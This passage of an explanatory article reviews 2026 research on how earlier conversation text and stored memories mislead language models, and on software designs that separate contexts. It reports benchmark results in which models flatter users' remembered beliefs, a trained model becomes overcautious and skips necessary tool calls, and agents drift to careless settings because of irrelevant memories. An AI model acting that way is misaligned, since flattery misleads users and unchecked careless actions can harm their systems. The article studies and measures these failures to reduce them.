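
The misleading history changed 32.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's right decisions into wrong ones. When the history showed a detail in an outdated format, the model copied that format 65.8% of the time. Larger models didn't reliably do better with misleading histories, since Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B.

Wu and colleagues use the same training method as before, in which the student replies with the misleading history in view and a teacher given the reliable summary scores its words. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 47.2% to 87.0%. Training on the right answers alone reached only 66.3% because the model became too cautious. It correctly refrained from making calls 98% of the time but made only 34% of the necessary calls correctly. Unlike in maths, a larger teacher helped, and the same student reached 91.9% with an 8B teacher.

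The trained model did better with misleading histories than the untrained one did with the reliable summary, so it must have learned something besides how to ignore the inserted records. It probably also learned when to use a tool at all. Its success rate rose less, from 62.3% to 74.3%, on calls to six tools that had never been the right choice in training.

This experiment comes closest to testing context isolation and retention together, because the agent has to ignore one part of its record while using others. It scored 84.5% with the original histories, so it hadn't simply stopped reading them. But the inserted records were always misleading, so a model could have learned to distrust anything that looked like one. Adding records that look the same but contain a genuine change, such as a new label that the tool now requires, would test for this.

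The method also depends on someone being able to write the reliable summary. For the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote both the summaries and the misleading records, and automatic checks confirmed that the right action hadn't changed. Human reviewers accepted 93.7% of the 1,000 items they checked. In a booking system, the rules and the state of the booking largely determine which facts matter, but an open-ended chat has no such reference.

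### Persona and values

None of these experiments tested whether training prevents changes in persona, opinions or values. They used tasks the researchers could score, such as maths, code and tool calls, and the trained models had at most 14 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover safety or refusals in open conversation.

Extending the recipe would mean deciding what the teacher should read. If it saw only the system prompt and the latest message, the student might keep its usual manner for longer, but it could also learn to ignore an earlier mention of suicide. Keeping all the user's messages but none of the model's replies would preserve that warning and remove any replies that had endorsed a delusion. However, the user's own account of the delusion would remain, and might be enough to lead the model to endorse it. Zheng and colleagues point out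 that a model which holds on to the user's requirements more firmly may also hold on to harmful ones.

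## How can software separate contexts without losing memory?

The developers of a chat product decide what text the model reads, so they can remove old material without retraining the model. The table lists five ways to do this and what each can lose.

| Design | What the model reads | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| New chat | Only the new request | Everything the user doesn't repeat |
| Selected turns | The turns that software picks | Turns that matter for a reason the software missed |
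| Restated task | A fresh description of what the user wants | Drafts and tool results that the description omits |
| Separate context for a subtask | Instructions for that subtask | Anything the instructions leave out |
| Outside memory | Stored facts that a search returns | Facts that nobody saved, and the situation in which the user mentioned them |

The users studied in *Conversations in Space* (2026) separated contexts by hand, using extra chats, browser tabs and copied text. They had to balance keeping the context against keeping the alternatives manageable. *Context-Agent* (2026) automates the separation by storing a conversation as a set of branching topics. A small language model helps decide whether a new message continues the current branch, starts another or returns to an old one. The main model then reads the current branch in full and summaries of the rest.

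In *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), an agent hands a subtask to a subagent, which starts with an empty context window and receives only its input and instructions. The main agent receives only the subagent's final output. No single model has to read a very long context, but the main agent must repeat any information the subagent needs. *LCM* (2026) also uses subagents but stops them from endlessly passing work on. Before a subagent can delegate, it has to describe the part it is handing over and the part it is keeping. If it would keep nothing, the software instructs it to do the work itself.

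*Spine* (2026) avoids the handover by having one agent do the subtask with its earlier context still in view. The agent then replaces the details of the subtask with a result, such as a note that the code compiles. This keeps those details from cluttering the main task, but the older history can still affect the subtask.

### Rebuilding the task from the user's messages

A restated task is only as good as the restatement. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) introduces AC3, a system in which a second model, the analyser, works before the assistant replies:

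1. The analyser reads the system prompt and the user's messages, but none of the assistant's replies, and describes what the user wants. Where messages conflict, it uses the latest.
2. It then reads the whole conversation and lists what the assistant got right and what conflicts with the description.
3. If it found a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description, the list of correct work and the user's latest message.

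This version is called Reset. The default, Gated Reset, also leaves the first turn or two alone and resets a conversation at most three times. Another version, Augment, keeps the full history and adds the analysis to it.

Augment depended on hiding the assistant's replies from the analyser in step 1. When the analyser could read them, Augment's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in maths, from 53% to 11% in code and from 32% to 8% in database queries. Without any analysis, the assistant scored 60%, 16% and 4%. Telling the analyser to rely only on what the user had stated didn't close the gap. These were single runs on about 20 problems each, so the sizes of these differences are rough, but an analyser that reads a mistaken answer seems to repeat the mistake.

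The researchers compared AC3 with keeping the full history, with deleting the assistant's replies (a blunter alternative to neutralisation) and with ERGO, an earlier method that rewrites the user's messages when the model becomes uncertain. The table shows GPT-5 mini's accuracy on split tasks.

| What the assistant read | Maths | Code | Databases | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60.0% | 15.8% | 4.0% | 34.8% |
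| User's messages only | 85.0% | 73.7% | 32.0% | 82.6% |
| ERGO | 80.0% | 43.9% | 12.0% | 43.5–52.2% |
| Gated Reset | 80.0% | 64.4% | 38.7% | 61.3% |

The researchers picked problems that the model usually failed when given its full history, which can exaggerate the gains. Related runs with other models also weaken the maths result, because the analyser's notes contained the answer to 47% of the problems and AC3 brought no gain on the rest.

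A test on all 107 split database tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini as the assistant, is more convincing. Accuracy was 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% with only the user's messages and 75.7% with Reset. It was 94.4% when the user gave the whole task at once, which means Reset recovered about half of the loss. On 100 coding tasks, Reset raised accuracy from 83% to 92%.

Summarising the history didn't produce these gains. When a model summarised the database conversations faithfully, accuracy was between 47.7% and 53.3%, even when the summaries used more computing than Reset. Faithful summaries keep the assistant's mistakes, and none of 340 such summaries pointed one out.

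AC3 helped less when the assistant's side of the conversation contained information the user hadn't supplied. In a simulated telephone helpdesk, an agent runs diagnostic tools to solve a customer's problem. Deleting the agent's side of the conversation also deleted the test results, and the agent failed every time. With Gated Reset, three models succeeded 58%, 58% and 72% of the time, compared with 68%, 70% and 79% with the full history. These differences weren't statistically significant, but no version of AC3 beat the full history.

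On real chats, GPT-5 mini, used as the judge, rated AC3's replies above those written with the full history 61 to 84% of the time, depending on the model and version. This result depends on the judge. In a separate check, GPT-5 mini rated Reset above deleting the assistant's replies, but three other judges rated the deletion higher. AC3 needs two or three extra model calls for each turn it analyses, which added about 20% to the cost of the helpdesk test.

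The researchers also tested whether Reset can distinguish good material from bad. They inserted one false and one true statement into the assistant's replies. Reset removed the false statement 98% of the time, but it usually removed the true one too. Of 66 passages the assistant had written naturally, it kept five, none of which had improved the answer. AC3 therefore works mainly by starting again from what the user wrote. For the toast, it would have the same weakness as MAIGO's clean version and keep "Answer in one line".

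### Memories in the wrong place

Software can store facts about the user outside the conversation, so it can start with a clean context without losing them. But any fact it puts back into the context can affect the reply, just as other text there can.

PersistBench measures this with 500 invented users, each with 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt and one request. In 200 cases, memories from another area of life should not affect the reply. In another 200, the question calls for a neutral answer, but the memories include a belief or self-image that the model could flatter. In the other 100, the reply needs a memory, so these cases test retention.

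| Model | Irrelevant memory affected the reply | Reply flattered the user | Needed memory missing or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, so these rates don't show how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. They also asked each question of the first two kinds three times and counted a failure if any reply was bad. If 53% of requests fail at least once in three tries, the failure rate for single replies could be between 22% and 53%. However, swapping the memories for another user's reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, so the memories do cause much of it.

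Filtering memories reduces leakage but also removes useful facts. One filter passed on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the request. At its strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and flattery from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a language model as the filter reduced leakage from 50% to 31% and raised these failures from 19% to 27%. It hardly changed flattery, probably because a remembered belief about the subject of a question is relevant and so passes the filter. The model then has to disagree with the belief to avoid flattery.

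Memories can also change what an agent does. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, describe a user who skims novels and asks an agent to merge a large product catalogue. The agent has to choose how thoroughly to check the data first. The user's reading habits are irrelevant to that choice, but a memory of them could lead the agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

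The researchers ran 105 such tasks with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. For each kind of memory, they calculated the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. The drift is

$$\Delta = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Across eight models, neutral memories worsened 5 to 12% of the settings, while biased memories worsened 38 to 83%.

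This is also a worst case, because the researchers had rewritten the tasks over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and some memories shared words with the settings. When they swapped in memories that showed the same trait but were written for other tasks, the drift fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 in GPT-5.4. Shared wording therefore explains only part of the effect.

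Drift also occurred with three widely used memory systems, which often recorded a user's preference without its original context. For example, "skims novels" can be recorded as "prefers quick checks", which leaves the model without the information that the preference was about reading.

Telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones lowered the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory from these tasks, where the memories and the work were clearly unrelated. On 50 harder cases adapted from PersistBench, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. For example, a filter that looks for mentions of food would miss a note that someone follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which matters when planning a meal because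 it suggests that they are vegetarian.

### Old and new versions of the same fact

A memory can be on the right subject but out of date. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) used real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. Search by similarity returned an outdated statement first 53% of the time, because the old and new statements name the same subject and match the question about equally well.

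Murshed then gave Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6 a current statement, either alone or beside one outdated version. The table shows their accuracy on 468 facts, first without and then with each statement's year.

| Statements, in order | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 99.1% → 95.3% | 98.7% → 98.5% |
| Current, outdated | 31.4% → 92.5% | 59.2% → 93.8% |
| Outdated, current | 85.0% → 97.0% | 63.7% → 97.2% |

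The order of the statements strongly affected Qwen's answers but had little effect on GLM's. Without dates, the question is ambiguous, like the one about the river's rival codes. Averaged over the two orders, Qwen scored 58% and GLM 61%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The main difference between the models is that Qwen usually chose the last statement it read. When the years were visible, both models answered well in either order.

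Improving the search can lower a model's accuracy if the results are presented in the wrong order. Sorting the search results by date put the current statement first 92.5% of the time, up from 46.4%, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. The current statement was now usually furthest from the question, with outdated ones after it. Presenting the same results in reverse raised Qwen's accuracy to 70%. When the software instead replaced old statements as new ones arrived, and could reliably recognise that they concerned the same fact, both models scored about 98%.

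In a smaller test with 150 facts, the memory software Graphiti marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search still returned them. Qwen answered 59% of questions correctly from those results and 89% when the valid facts came first. With ERASE, a published method that edits stored facts when new ones arrive, 98% of answers were correct when GLM did the editing. When Qwen did the editing, it sometimes deleted facts about unrelated people, and for 13% of the facts the search returned no version at all. Overwriting facts is riskier than showing their dates because a wrong deletion is permanent.

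Better search can't prevent every error of this kind. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, used a version of an existing memory test in which the prompt already contains every fact needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 36 of 306 questions. Judge models from two families both classified 16 of those failures as answers based on outdated or incomplete facts. Human reviewers tended to attribute failures to this cause less often, so 16, or about 5% of all the questions, is an upper estimate.

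Failures are far more common when one fact depends on another. Suppose the user budgets $400 a month for hosting, and the assistant calculates a yearly cost of $4,800. If she later corrects the budget to $600, the yearly cost becomes $7,200, even if nobody mentions it again. Fan and colleagues built 234 conversations around changes like this, designed to defeat shortcuts such as trusting the most frequently mentioned value. DeepSeek answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly with the whole history in its context. Length probably wasn't the reason, since it did no better on the shorter conversations of only about 3,000 tokens.

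Their own system, StateMem, records each fact, what it depends on and what has replaced it. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy to 36.3%. Extracting the facts alone gave 17.4%, and also marking which ones had been replaced raised this to 29.8%, the largest single gain. The researchers regard these gains as an upper bound because StateMem's design resembles the rules they used to build the test.

A simpler version, which adds no extra model calls, asks the model to write out the history of each relevant value before answering. In tests of 60 questions, this improved accuracy by 15 to 32 points more than asking for general notes within the same word limit. A model can therefore have the right facts and still need help working out which are current.

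### The toast in two designs

Suppose the software gives each subject its own branch. When the user asks for a toast, it opens a new branch with her request and a short summary of the debugging session. The new branch omits the forty short answers and the guess about time zones. But the summary may well also leave out why she had to finish by Friday, along with Marta's name. When she returns to the website, the original branch still contains the corrected budget, the one-line rule and the ban on changing the live site.

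In the other design, the software saves facts as she mentions them, then starts each request with a clean context and a few of them retrieved by search. The search would probably find "Her sister Marta is getting married on Saturday" when she asks for a wedding toast, because the two closely match. But if the software saved her one-line rule as "prefers one-line answers", the toast may still come out one line long.

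Returning to the website is also harder in this design. A search for the hosting budget may find both $400 and $600, and without dates the model may pick the wrong one. A request such as "Publish the fix" shares few words with "Don't change the live site until I tell you to", so a search by similarity could miss that instruction. If the software saves only what the user writes, it has no record of the model's time-zone guess, and the model may repeat it.

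The designs fail in different situations, so a product could combine them, with a branch for each subject and a small store of facts that all branches share. Each stored fact would need a date and a scope, such as "one-line answers, while debugging". The dates would show which budget is current. The scope is harder to record because the user never stated it, so the software would have to infer it from what she was doing at the time.

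### Who should decide what is relevant?

The model that writes the reply is well placed to judge which earlier material is relevant, because it has access to the whole conversation. But reading that material also exposes it to the influence it is supposed to resist. AC3's analyser did much worse when its input included the assistant's replies, and GPT-5.4 continued to act on memories after being instructed to ignore irrelevant ones. A separate filter keeps such material out of the model's input, but it has to choose what to remove before the model works out the answer, and some facts turn out to be relevant only during that process.

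The user knows what she meant, and some products let her choose which context to use. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users of Anthropic's coding agent can return to an earlier point in a conversation, copy the conversation into a new branch, or give a subtask to a subagent. The branch and the subagent's context both include the full conversation, so both would still contain the forty short answers before the toast. Returning to a point before those answers would remove them, but she would also lose the later conversation unless she had copied it first.

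Few people will want to manage branches themselves for a wedding toast. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) divides that work between the user and the model. It favours opening a new branch for a brief question on another subject, even if the question is easy to answer. The software could open a branch for the toast and let the user overrule that choice.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of an AI companion, recommends checking the user's permission as well as the memory's relevance before fetching it. For example, a user's divorce might be relevant to a speech about marriage, but she may not want it mentioned. The paper also suggests that replies link to the memories they used, so that people can correct or delete them.

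*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, showing users replies that draw on memory in different ways and learning from their preferences. This suits matters of taste, such as how personal a toast should be, but it is less suited to preventing flattery because people may prefer a reply that agrees with them.

The user also needs to be more involved when she can't easily see a mistake. If the toast is too short, she can ask for a longer one. But if a memory of her impatience leads an agent to skip a backup before it changes the live site, she may not find out until she needs the backup. Dabas and colleagues point out that agents' actions typically run without anyone checking the individual settings. Software could therefore choose the context for a toast by itself, but show her the settings and any memories it supplied before an action she can't undo.
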